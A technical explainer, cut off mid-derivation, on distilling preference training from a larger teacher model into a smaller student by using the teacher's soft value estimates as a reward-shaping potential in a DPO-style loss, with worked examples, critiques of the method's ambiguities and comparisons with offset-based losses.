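# Using a larger teacher model's value estimates to shape a smaller student's training on preference pairs

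## Preference pairs, value functions and reward shaping

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After first training the model on a large body of text, developers usually train it further on human judgments of its answers. Many of these judgments are preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same prompt (the user's question or instruction), one labelled preferred and the other rejected. These comparisons are often easier to collect than ideal answers from experts.

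Knowledge distillation is another way to improve a small model, in which the small model (the student) learns to reproduce the behaviour of a larger teacher. In the usual version, the loss penalizes the distance between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each next token (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*). When developers can see only the teacher's text, they train the student on that text instead (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*).

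Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two kinds of training in a method they call Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD). The student trains on preference pairs, while a larger teacher that has already gone through preference training estimates how promising each unfinished answer is. This kind of estimate comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions to collect reward.

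### What a preference pair leaves out

Most methods that train on preference pairs rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that only the difference between two rewards affects which answer a rater picks. Writing y_w for the preferred ("winning") answer and y_l for the rejected ("losing") one:

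P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, raters pick each one half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, raters pick the better answer about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95% of the time.

Under this model, raters agree more often when the gap is larger. But a typical dataset has only one label for each pair, which can't show how often raters would agree. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) gives the example of harmful or toxic text. An annotator will reject a toxic answer much more strongly than a slightly clumsy one, but both pairs get the same label.

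More labels would help only up to a point. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider raters whose judgments are noisier on some prompts than on others. With win-or-lose labels from such raters, the reward gap can be estimated only relative to the noise, so a gap of 3 with three times the noise produces the same 73% win rate as a gap of 1.

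This matters more for small models, which seem to gain less from such labels than large ones do. Gao and colleagues measured a clear improvement in a model with 7 billion parameters and a very slight decline in one with 500 million. Kwon and colleagues start from the coarseness of the label, and argue that a small model, with its limited capacity, needs to learn which answer is better and by how much.

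### The DPO loss

The older way to use preference pairs has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, usually about as large as the language model, to the labelled pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to use the pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. TVKD modifies their method, DPO.

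The derivation starts from the objective of the older method. A policy π is a rule that assigns probabilities to answers, and a language model is one. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution:

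π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards answers with high reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also works in the other direction, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

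Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

Loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

Training adjusts π to minimize the average of this loss over all the pairs. Each β log term is the model's implicit reward for an answer. It is positive if the answer is more likely under π than under the reference model, and negative if it is less likely. The difference between the two terms is the margin, and a larger margin means a smaller loss.

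At the start of training π equals π_ref, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the preferred answer then becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. With β = 1 the margin is log 4, about 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1 the same change gives a margin of only 0.14 and a loss of 0.63, so moving further from the reference can still reduce the loss substantially. A smaller β therefore permits larger departures from the reference model.

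The gradient of the loss pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a weight proportional to 1 − σ(margin). This factor is one half when the margin is zero, approaches one for pairs the model ranks incorrectly by a wide margin, and approaches zero for pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin. It does not depend on how strongly the annotator preferred one answer over the other. *MixDPO* (2026) similarly notes that using a single β for the whole dataset amounts to assuming that every label is equally decisive.

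Amini and colleagues deal with this by subtracting an offset from the margin inside the loss. The offset is a fixed number for each pair, larger when the preferred answer is much better, so the model has to separate such a pair more widely to reach the same loss. This requires a measure of the difference in quality, from human grades or an automatic score. In TVKD, a teacher model provides that measure token by token.

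### Text generation as a decision process

Defining rewards for single tokens requires treating an answer as a sequence of choices rather than a single choice. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) recasts DPO in this way, and Kwon and colleagues adopt its description.

The state s is the prompt plus the answer tokens written so far, and an action a is the choice of the next token. Transitions are deterministic because each new state is the old one with the chosen token appended. When the model picks a special end marker, the process enters a terminal state, and no reward can follow.

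Each state contains everything written up to that point, so it can be reached in only one way and never revisited, unlike a position in chess. The states therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and the complete answers at the leaves, and each state determines both the previous state and the token that was added to it.

Each action earns a reward r(s, a), which may be zero, and the return of an answer is the sum of the rewards along its path. Tasks in reinforcement learning often discount later rewards, counting them for less than earlier ones, but work on language models generally does not. Two more quantities look ahead from a given point:

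- The state value V(s) is the total future reward that a policy can expect to collect from state s onward.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation after a particular next token: the reward for that token plus the value of the state it leads to.

In a toy language with two tokens, A and B, every answer is two tokens long. The reward comes with the second token and is 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for either BA or BB.

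A state's value depends on the policy followed from that state. Under a policy that tosses a coin for each token, the expected reward is 1 after writing A (the average of 2 and 0) and also 1 after writing B. Under a policy that always makes the best choice, the value is 2 after A, 1 after B, and 2 at the prompt.

Choosing the best token every time makes for a rigid writer, and language models keep some randomness. The theory accommodates this by adding a reward for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible tokens. The weight on this reward is β. The best achievable value is then the soft value:

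V(s) = β log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a)/β )

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. With β = 1, the soft value in the toy language is log(e² + e⁰), or 2.13, after A and log(e¹ + e¹), or 1.69, after B. At the prompt it is log(e^2.13 + e^1.69), or 2.63. The soft value exceeds the best available reward by 0.69 after B but by only 0.13 after A, because the two continuations after B are equally good. Kwon and colleagues therefore read the soft value as a rough measure of how many good choices are available in a state.

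β has a large effect on these numbers. At β = 0.1 the soft values after A and B are 2.00 and 1.07, close to the ordinary best values of 2 and 1. At β = 5 they are 4.57 and 4.47, and the difference between a good first token and a poor one has nearly disappeared.

The advantage of a token is its action value minus the value of the state in which the model chooses it, Q(s, a) − V(s). Under the best policy with an entropy reward, the advantage equals β times the log-probability of the token. In the toy language with β = 1, the first token A has an advantage of 2.13 − 2.63 = −0.50, so the policy generates it with probability e^(−0.50), about 61%. The second A has an advantage of −0.13. Adding both advantages to the soft value at the prompt gives 2.63 − 0.50 − 0.13 = 2.00, the return of AA.

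Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues obtain the DPO loss from this identity. The return of an answer equals the value at the prompt plus a sum over its tokens. Two answers to one prompt share the value at the prompt, so it cancels from their difference, much as Z(x) did before. Once the penalty for leaving the reference model is included, each log-probability becomes a log-ratio to the reference model, and the margin is the difference between two sums over tokens. The same algebra gives an expression for each token:

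β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(next state) − V(s)

So at the optimum, a token's implicit reward is its actual reward plus the change in value it causes. The 2024 paper looks for this pattern in trained models by introducing two errors into a summary of an internet post about a job offer. One raises the salary from 38,000 to 250,000, and the other turns an entry-level job into a management position. A DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters gave the erroneous tokens implicit rewards that stood out from the rest, even though its training labels covered only whole summaries. The test is qualitative and uses only a few examples, so it is suggestive at most.

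### Shaping the reward

A reward that arrives only at the end of a long sequence is hard to learn from. An old remedy, shaping, adds extra rewards along the way to guide the learner, but these can teach the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the extra reward on every lap.

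Potential-based shaping closes this loophole. The designer picks a potential, which is any function that gives each state a number, and adds the following shaping term to the reward for every step:

F = potential(next state) − potential(present state)

The cyclist would now lose on the way out exactly what it gained on the way in, and a full circle would earn nothing extra. (This is the form without discounting, which is the one that applies to language models.)

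Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping of this form does not change which policies are optimal, whatever the potential. Conversely, they proved that an added reward without this form may lead the learner to a worse policy, unless more is known about the process. The theorem has conditions, including one on the terminal potential when there is no discounting.

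The theorem allows any potential but doesn't identify which ones help. Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, that the value function of the best policy would be an excellent choice. We can see why in the toy language by setting the potential to the ordinary best value, which is 2 at the prompt, 2 after A, 1 after B and 0 for every complete answer.

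| Answer | Original reward (first token, second token) | Reward with shaping (first token, second token) | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| AB | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | −2 |
| BA | 0, 1 | −1, 0 | −1 |
| BB | 0, 1 | −1, 0 | −1 |

Shaping lowers every return by 2, the potential at the prompt, so the order of the answers and the gaps between their returns stay the same. But a learner that starts with B now receives the penalty of 1 immediately, on the token that caused it. Without shaping, it would get no sign of the mistake until the answer was complete, and would then have to work out which of the two tokens caused it. The shaped rewards are the advantages under the best policy.

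A potential only has to approximate the value function reasonably well to be useful, and if the exact function were known, no training would be needed. An already trained policy is a natural source of such an approximation. In *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues had earlier used shaping to transfer a policy learned on one task to another.

Kwon and colleagues propose using the teacher's value as the potential. At each token of the preferred and rejected answers, they subtract the teacher's soft value before the token from its soft value after, scale the difference by a weight α, and add the result to the student's reward. This raises the reward when the teacher's estimate of the answer's prospects rises after a token and lowers it when the estimate falls. The preference labels still determine which answer should win, and the authors rely on the 1999 theorem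 for their claim that adding the teacher's term doesn't change the best policy under those labels.

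## Reading a state value from the teacher

Shaping with the teacher's value requires an estimate of that value at every state along both answers in a pair. In reinforcement learning, developers usually train a separate model to estimate such values. Kwon and colleagues instead compute them from the scores the teacher already produces when it predicts the next token.

### From logits to values

At each position, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Kwon and colleagues treat the logit of token a in state s as the soft action value Q(s, a), which leads to a short procedure:

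1. Fine-tune the teacher on good answers, then train it with DPO.
2. Run the teacher once over every preferred and rejected answer in the dataset.
3. At each position, compute V(s) = β log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a)/β ) over the whole vocabulary.

The method doesn't require generating new text or training a value model. It took about three hours in total on four RTX 4090 graphics cards.

The formula in step 3 follows from the definition of the soft value as the expected action value, or average Q, plus β times the entropy of the policy. If the teacher picks tokens with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), the log-probability of a token is Q/β minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q/β) over all tokens. Entropy is the negative of the average log-probability, so adding β times the entropy cancels the average Q and leaves β times the log-sum-exp.

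The step that needs a justification is calling the logits action values at all. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that any language model's logits are the optimal soft action values for some reward. The best policy under an entropy reward is a softmax over Q/β, and a language model sampled at temperature β is a softmax over its logits divided by β. So one can set Q equal to the logits and V to their log-sum-exp, and then look for a reward that makes these values correct. With no reference model in the objective, that reward is

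r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(next state)

with V = 0 once the answer is complete. A penalty for leaving the reference model adds the term −β log π_ref(a|s).

Each set of logits gives exactly one reward in this way, and two different rewards can never share the same action values. At the last position in an answer where two rewards differ, the rewards after that position are identical, so the action values there must differ too. This argument relies on the tree structure of text.

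The result holds for a network with random weights as well as for a well-trained one, so it can't show that a teacher's logits track the quality of an answer. Rafailov and colleagues also warn that the reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. DPO training adds information about quality, but only through the teacher's probabilities, and V depends on more than those probabilities.

### The constant that training leaves free

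Adding the same number to every logit in a state raises V by that number but doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax divides out the common factor. The table shows three sets of logits for a three-token vocabulary, all giving the same probabilities.

| Scores for the three tokens | Probabilities | V at β = 1 | V at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 2.41 | 3.36 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 5.41 | 6.36 |
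| −0.41, −1.41, −2.41 (log-probabilities) | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0 | 0.95 |

Two teachers with the logits in the first two rows would generate identical text, but their values differ by 3. If this difference appeared in only one state of an answer, it would raise the shaping term by 3 for the token leading into that state and lower it by 3 for the next token, without reflecting anything about either token.

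Rafailov and colleagues point out that this free parameter can make the sequence of values uneven, and they identify it with the potential in reward shaping theory. It is harmless for their purposes because all the shifted versions lead to the same policy and preferences, but TVKD uses the value itself as its signal.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) give the general form of the problem in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, which studies how to infer a reward from an expert's observed behaviour. They prove that any function of the state that meets a mild technical condition can be the value function for some reward under which the observed policy is optimal. Every reward compatible with the policy corresponds to some such value function. To single one out, they choose the reward that is smallest in mean square over the states and actions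 the expert visits.

Their proof covers endless tasks with discounting, but for text the main point takes one line to check. Choose any V for the unfinished states, set it to zero for complete answers, and define

r(s, a) = V(s) + β log π(a|s) − V(next state)

Given a state value V(s), the action value is V(s) + β log π(a|s). For any choice of V, the log-sum-exp of these action values at temperature β is V(s), because the probabilities add up to one. So the teacher's policy alone, however good, can't determine which V is right.

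The usual training does not determine the overall level of the logits either. Next-token prediction, fine-tuning on good answers and DPO all compute their losses from probabilities, which stay the same when a constant is added to every logit in a state. Some pretraining recipes include a small penalty on the log-sum-exp for numerical stability, but it pulls the level towards zero in good and bad states alike.

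The temperature adds a complication. Writing π for the teacher's ordinary next-token probabilities, V splits into two parts:

V(s) = log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a) ) + β log Σ_a π(a|s)^(1/β)

The first part of V is the free level. The second depends only on the probabilities and measures how widely the teacher spreads them across tokens. When β = 1, the second part is zero, so V equals the free level. When β is above 1, the second part rises as more tokens become plausible, which fits Kwon and colleagues' reading of the value as a count of good choices. When β is below 1, it falls as more tokens become plausible.

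The theory does not make clear which β to use. Language models learn their probabilities at temperature 1, so at any β other than 1 the formula describes a flattened or sharpened version of the teacher. Kwon and colleagues trained their teacher with a DPO β of 0.05 and then tried values from 0.1 to 5 for TVKD. Their paper also writes the formula in several ways: the lemma has β both inside and outside the logarithm, the last line of its proof omits the outer β, and the table comparing potentials omits both.

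### Could raw logits still be informative?

The level of the logits in each state is a free constant in theory, but it needn't be random. A network computes its logits from an internal representation of the text, using the same weights for every state, so their level may well vary with the topic, the position in the answer or how familiar the text is. DPO changes those weights and can shift the level as a side effect. Some of this variation could correlate with the quality of an answer, but the correlation would be an accident of the particular network and might not hold for another teacher.

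Kwon and colleagues give one token-level example, an answer about photosynthesis. The teacher's value rises most at words central to the explanation, such as "sunlight", "chlorophyll" and "capture". This is weak evidence that the value tracks quality, because content words also change what can plausibly come next, so a measure of the teacher's uncertainty could pick out the same words.

Two of the alternative potentials tested, the probability of the teacher's top token and the gap between its top two probabilities, depend only on probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change them. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of ten, students trained with these potentials scored 3.79 and 3.90 respectively, compared with 3.97 for the log-sum-exp and 3.70 for plain DPO. The gap potential therefore achieved most of the log-sum-exp's gain over plain DPO, although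 it does not depend on the logit level.

The average logit, which includes the free level in full, scored only 3.45, although it nearly tied with the log-sum-exp in head-to-head comparisons. These are single scores without error bars, and the gap between 3.90 and 3.97 may be noise. Still, the scores give little reason to think that the level of the logits is what helps.

A direct test that would take little compute is to subtract the free level from every stored logit, recompute V and train the student again. If the student did equally well, the level contributed nothing. Another test would compare the rises and falls in V with the average reward of completions sampled from the same states. Kwon and colleagues report neither test, and they acknowledge that a badly estimated value could interfere with learning.

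Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, also treat a fine-tuned model's logits as soft action values, but they avoid reading V from them because they consider it tricky to estimate. They reward each token with its log-probability under the final model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through training. Adding the same constant to all the logits in a state doesn't change this reward. In one example, they changed the rate in an overtime pay calculation from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward.

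The same idea gives a better-defined value for a DPO-trained teacher under the extra assumption that all the reward arrives with the last token. This assumption removes the ambiguity, so DPO's implicit rewards, summed over a partial answer, equal the value at the end of that partial answer minus the value at the prompt.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested such sums of log-ratios on partial answers. Sums computed from only the first half of each answer identified the preferred one of two answers 74% to 80% of the time, in models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. DPO-style training therefore teaches a model something about how good an unfinished answer is likely to turn out, and this can be read from the log-ratios without relying on the level of the logits.

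### What to store and where to stop

The published formula needs the teacher's raw logits, so anyone who precomputes the teacher's output to use with it has to save those. Many tools instead save normalised log-probabilities, which have lost the free level. At β = 1, these give V = 0 in every state, so the shaping term disappears. At other temperatures, V contains only the measure of spread. Multiplying the log-probabilities by β first, so that the temperatures match, makes V zero again.

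Saving only the most likely tokens is also risky. Suppose a vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the top logit is 20 and all the others are 5. At β = 1, keeping just the top 50 logits lowers V by only 0.04. At β = 2, the setting that worked best for Kwon and colleagues, it lowers V by about 8.5, because a higher temperature gives much more weight to the many unlikely tokens. The error also varies from state to state, so it doesn't cancel in the shaping term. Saving the top 50 probabilities instead of logits would also lose the logits' overall level.

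Kwon and colleagues don't make clear which of these they did. They write in their appendix that they precomputed and saved the top 50 probabilities for the distillation methods, but also that they saved the DPO teacher's logits over the whole dataset for TVKD. Perhaps the first statement describes only the competing methods, but the paper doesn't say so and links to no code. Their conference slides don't mention storage.

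Storing the full logits for 7,000 pairs, with answers of 500 tokens each, a vocabulary of 128,000 and two bytes per logit, would take about 1.8 terabytes. Computing V while the full logits are still in memory and saving one number per position is simpler and needs only about 28 megabytes. However, each β requires its own set of values.

The last position needs a separate decision. Summed over an answer, the shaping terms cancel except for the first and last values, and the two answers in a pair share the first. So the last value matters more than any other. There are three obvious ways to define it:

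- Read it just before the end marker, where the teacher has had plenty of training. At β = 2, it would partly reflect whether the teacher considers the answer finished, since a teacher that is sure the end marker comes next spreads its probability very little.
- Read it after the end marker. The network will produce logits there, but fine-tuning on single answers normally provides no next token to learn from, so these logits may never have received any training for this purpose.
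- Set it to zero, as Rafailov and colleagues do for every terminal state.

Kwon and colleagues don't state which position they used. Their derivation sets the optimal value to zero at terminal states, but elsewhere they refer to a terminal value from the teacher. Without this detail, two teams carefully reproducing TVKD could train their students on different signals.

### Other sources of a value

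The main alternatives to the teacher's logits cost more, but most of them estimate something better defined.

| Source | What it requires | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | One pass of the teacher over the data | Arbitrary level in each state |
| DPO log-ratios | One pass each of the teacher and its reference model | Assumes that reward arrives only at the end |
| Trained value head | Answers with rewards, and a training run | Noisy estimates, worst in mid-answer |
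| Coherent reward model | A reward-model training run on preference pairs | Only approximates the expected final score |
| Sampled completions | Thousands of generations per answer, each with a reward | Sampling noise |
| In-context value model | Dozens of scored attempts per prompt, and long inputs | Untested outside mathematics |

A value head is an extra output on a language model, trained to predict the final reward from every position. It gets little guidance about individual tokens because all the positions in an answer share the same target. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a value model trained this standard way on mathematics problems, where the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. Its squared error was 0.17 early in a solution, 0.29 in the middle and 0.05 near the end. Guessing 0.5 everywhere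 gives a squared error of at most 0.25, so the model did worse than a fixed guess in the middle of a solution.

The true values for this test came from sampling eight completions from each of nine evenly spaced states in 16 solutions and averaging the rewards for each state. Sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the ordinary value, without the entropy reward, under the policy that generates the completions. But eight completions leave a standard error of up to 0.18, and halving it takes four times as many completions. At eight completions per token, a 500-token answer would need 4,000 completions. Open-ended answers would also need a reward model or a judge to score every completion. Sampling is therefore better suited to checking other estimates than to labelling a whole dataset.

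Manvi and colleagues' own method gives the value model the partial solution along with up to 32 other attempts at the same problem and their rewards. From these the model can infer what a correct solution looks like and how the policy tends to go wrong. The errors fell to 0.08, 0.12 and 0.02. Accuracy improved slowly with more attempts, and each doubling reduced the prediction loss by about 10%. The extra attempts must be independent of the solution under evaluation. When the researchers included that solution and its reward, the model learned to copy the reward, and its estimates for individual tokens became useless.

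Better value estimates made a large difference in training. The researchers used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and made the change in value each token's only training signal. This change is also TVKD's shaping term. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the untrained model scored 9.5%. Training with the ordinary value model raised the score to 11.5%, and training with the in-context one raised it to 29.3%. All these experiments used a single 1.7-billion-parameter model and right-or-wrong rewards, so we don't yet know whether the method works for general preferences.

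A coherent reward model is closer to what TVKD needs, because it learns from preference pairs. Ordinary reward models train only on the score at the last token, and Nikulkov found that the better answer had the higher score at the halfway point only 48% to 60% of the time. Nikulkov's method adds penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss for the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and for the squared difference between neighbouring scores. Because the average minimizes expected squared error, each score moves towards the expected final score given the text so far.

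With these penalties, the largest model's accuracy at the halfway point reached 89%, and accuracy on complete answers barely changed. When an answer listing the Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered afterwards. The method needs no new labels or changes to the model's architecture. In PPO, using one frozen model for both rewards and values reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%.

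The Bradley-Terry loss also leaves a constant undetermined, but only one per prompt. The penalties link all the scores in an answer, so this constant cancels out of every shaping term. The scores still only approximate the expected final score, especially early in an answer. They also reflect continuations like those in the training data, which may differ from what the teacher or student would write.

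For a developer who has preference pairs and enough compute for another training run, a coherent reward model looks like a better source of values than raw logits, at least with a large model. With 14 billion parameters or more, it clearly beat the DPO log-ratios on half-finished answers. Among the smaller Qwen3 models, the log-ratios did about as well or better, though they were about 6 to 7 points less accurate than an ordinary reward model on complete answers. Nikulkov tested the coherent model in PPO but not as a potential in DPO, so its advantage in DPO is still a conjecture. Before training a student on any of these values, a developer could check them without much compute by sampling completions from a few hundred states.

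## Adding the teacher's value to the preference loss

Kwon and colleagues add the changes in the teacher's value from state to state to the student's reward, then derive a loss by the same steps that lead to DPO. Many distillation methods instead penalize the student for differing from the teacher's token probabilities. In their conference slides, Kwon and colleagues argue that such a penalty can conflict with the preference labels.

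### From the shaped reward to the loss

Write V_T for the teacher's soft value and V for the best value achievable in the student's own task. The shaped reward for one token is

r(s, a) + α( V_T(next state) − V_T(s) )

With this reward, the identity for a token's implicit reward at the optimum becomes

β log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + α( V_T(next state) − V_T(s) ) + V(next state) − V(s)

The next step is to solve for r(s, a) and add up all the tokens in an answer. The changes in V collapse to minus its value at the prompt, because no reward follows a complete answer. Writing S(y) for the sum of the teacher's changes over answer y, this gives

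r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − α S(y) + V(prompt)

As in DPO, V(prompt) cancels from the difference between the two answers' rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the TVKD loss for one pair, in which "margin" is the ordinary DPO margin:

Loss = −log σ( margin − α( S(y_w) − S(y_l) ) )

The teacher's term is added to the reward, so the student's log-ratios represent the original reward r plus that term. The labels reflect only r, so the loss has to subtract the teacher's term before comparing the student with the labels.

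In the main text, Kwon and colleagues give a simpler loss without a reference model. An entropy reward replaces the penalty for leaving the reference, and β log π(y|x) replaces the log-ratio. This makes the start of training very different, because length would largely decide which pairs the student learns from. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 120, and the student gives each token an average log-probability of −1. At β = 2 the margin is already 40, so the student learns almost nothing from the pair. With the lengths swapped, the margin would be −40 and the pair would get almost full weight.

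The paper describes leaving out the reference model as a simplification and restores it in an appendix, but it doesn't state which version the experiments used. The version with the reference model is safer to implement. The published derivation also contains two slips. One line attaches α to the student's future value instead of the teacher's term, and another replaces the shaping term for the last token with the teacher's value before that token. Neither carries over into the final formulas.

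### One number per pair

The sum S(y) equals the teacher's last value minus its first. Suppose the teacher's value is 5.0 at the prompt and then 5.6, 5.1 and 5.9 after the three tokens of a short answer. The changes are +0.6, −0.5 and +0.8, which add up to 0.9, the same as 5.9 − 5.0. If the two middle values had been 2 and 9, the sum would still be 0.9.

So S(y) equals the teacher's value at the end of the answer minus its value at the prompt. Both answers share the prompt, so that value cancels too, leaving

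d = V_T(end of preferred answer) − V_T(end of rejected answer)

Loss = −log σ( margin − αd )

The teacher's whole contribution is a fixed offset for each pair. The gradient shows what this means for individual tokens:

−β · σ(αd − margin) · ( ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) )

The teacher affects training only through the factor σ(αd − margin), which multiplies the update for every token in both answers. In the photosynthesis example, the teacher's value rose sharply at "chlorophyll", but the word gets no extra weight in training. The rise affects training only if it lasts until the end of the answer. Shaping can guide individual choices when a learner responds to each reward separately, as in Manvi and colleagues' experiments with PPO. DPO compares only the totals for whole answers, so Kwon and colleagues are right to call their signal a sequence-level reward.

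Because of the cancellation, a developer needs the teacher's logits only at the last position of each answer. These are enough to compute d for any β. For 7,000 pairs and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, they take up about 3.6 gigabytes, compared with 1.8 terabytes for all positions. The teacher and student can also use different tokenizers, since the end of an answer is the same place for both.

The effect of the teacher's value depends on how one defines that value at the end of an answer. If it is zero for every complete answer, d is zero for every pair and TVKD is identical to DPO.

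### Other losses with an offset

Amini and colleagues had already published a loss of this form, in which the offset is α times an increasing function of the gap between the two answers' quality scores. They justify the offset by noting that the Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each answer's reward and picking the answer with the higher total. The probability that the preferred answer wins by more than Δ is then σ(margin − Δ), so training with an offset maximizes the probability that the preferred answer wins by at least that offset.

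"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" usually sets the offset to the logarithm of the score gap. One experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews, using 14 values of β and two random seeds for each method. With 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, all the runs with the best trade-offs between positive sentiment and distance from the starting model used the offset. With 7,500 pairs, 66% of them did. In a second experiment, on toxic text, the offset cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while plain DPO barely reduced it. The results for summaries were weaker. In tests with only 100 prompts, the offset model won between 48% and 62% of comparisons with the DPO model, depending on the sampling temperature.

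In these experiments, the same scores determined both the label and the offset, so the two always agreed about which answer was better. TVKD's offset comes from a teacher that may rank the answers in the opposite order from the label, in which case d is negative.

Other methods take the offset from elsewhere:

- SimPO, by Meng, Xia and Chen, subtracts the same constant for every pair, divides each log-probability by the answer's length and drops the reference model.
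- Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, set it from the student's current margin, with larger offsets for pairs that the student already separates clearly.
- *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments about which of two preferences is stronger, and takes the margin on the weaker one as the offset for the stronger.
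- *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets it from the priority levels of two conflicting instructions.

Khorasani and colleagues compared several of these losses on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators also rated how strong each preference was. They used a reward model to evaluate each method's answers against those of plain DPO on 800 prompts. The table gives win rates with 95% confidence intervals.

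| Method | Llama model with 1 billion parameters | Llama model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Offset proportional to the strength rating | 50.6% (47.2–53.9) | 54.8% (51.4–58.2) |
| Offset DPO (Amini and colleagues) | 51.4% (47.9–54.8) | 52.8% (49.4–56.2) |
| Offset from the student's margin (Sun and colleagues) | 54.6% (51.3–57.9) | 49.8% (46.4–53.2) |
| SimPO | 51.2% (47.7–54.8) | 58.9% (55.6–62.4) |

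None of these methods clearly beat plain DPO at both sizes. The researchers trained each model with a single random seed and didn't retune every method, so small differences mean little. Their own method did better, winning 61.5% and 65.3%, but it also divides by answer length and by a learned noise level for each prompt. The first row uses human ratings of the training pairs. Those ratings should be a better guide to quality gaps than a teacher's logits, so the result is a reason to expect modest gains from TVKD's offset.

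### Agreement and disagreement with the label

Suppose the student's margin on a pair is 0.3 and α is 0.7. The gradient weight, σ(αd − margin), then depends on d as follows.

| Case | d | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | none | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Teacher agrees with the label | +0.8 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Teacher disagrees with the label | −0.8 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Agreement between the teacher and the preference label makes the update about a third stronger than in plain DPO, and disagreement makes it about 30% weaker. The weight is always positive, so disagreement can't reverse an update. Even with d = −10, the pair pushes the student towards the preferred answer, with a weight of 0.0007.

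In one check, Kwon and colleagues summed the shaping terms over each answer and reported that the total identified the preferred answer only 25.8% of the time. Taken at face value, this means that d is negative for about three quarters of pairs, and that TVKD mostly weakens updates. But log-probabilities scored only about 20% on the same check, and random guessing should give 50%, so Kwon and colleagues may have counted something stricter than which answer had the higher total. A developer can measure how often a particular teacher agrees with the labels by counting the signs of d before training.

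The size of αd relative to β matters as much as its sign. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that plain DPO already has a target, which is the reference model's gap in log-probability between the two answers. TVKD raises that target by αd/β. With α = 0.7 and d = 0.8, the increase is 0.28 at β = 2 but 5.6 at β = 0.1. To reach the same loss as in plain DPO, the student's ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's must be 1.3 times as large at β = 2 and 270 times as large at β = 0.1.

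### The target when raters disagree

Suppose that a fraction p of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Let m be the student's margin for A over B, and let d be the teacher's value at the end of A minus its value at the end of B. A label in favour of B reverses the sign of both, so the average loss is

−p log σ(m − αd) − (1 − p) log σ(αd − m)
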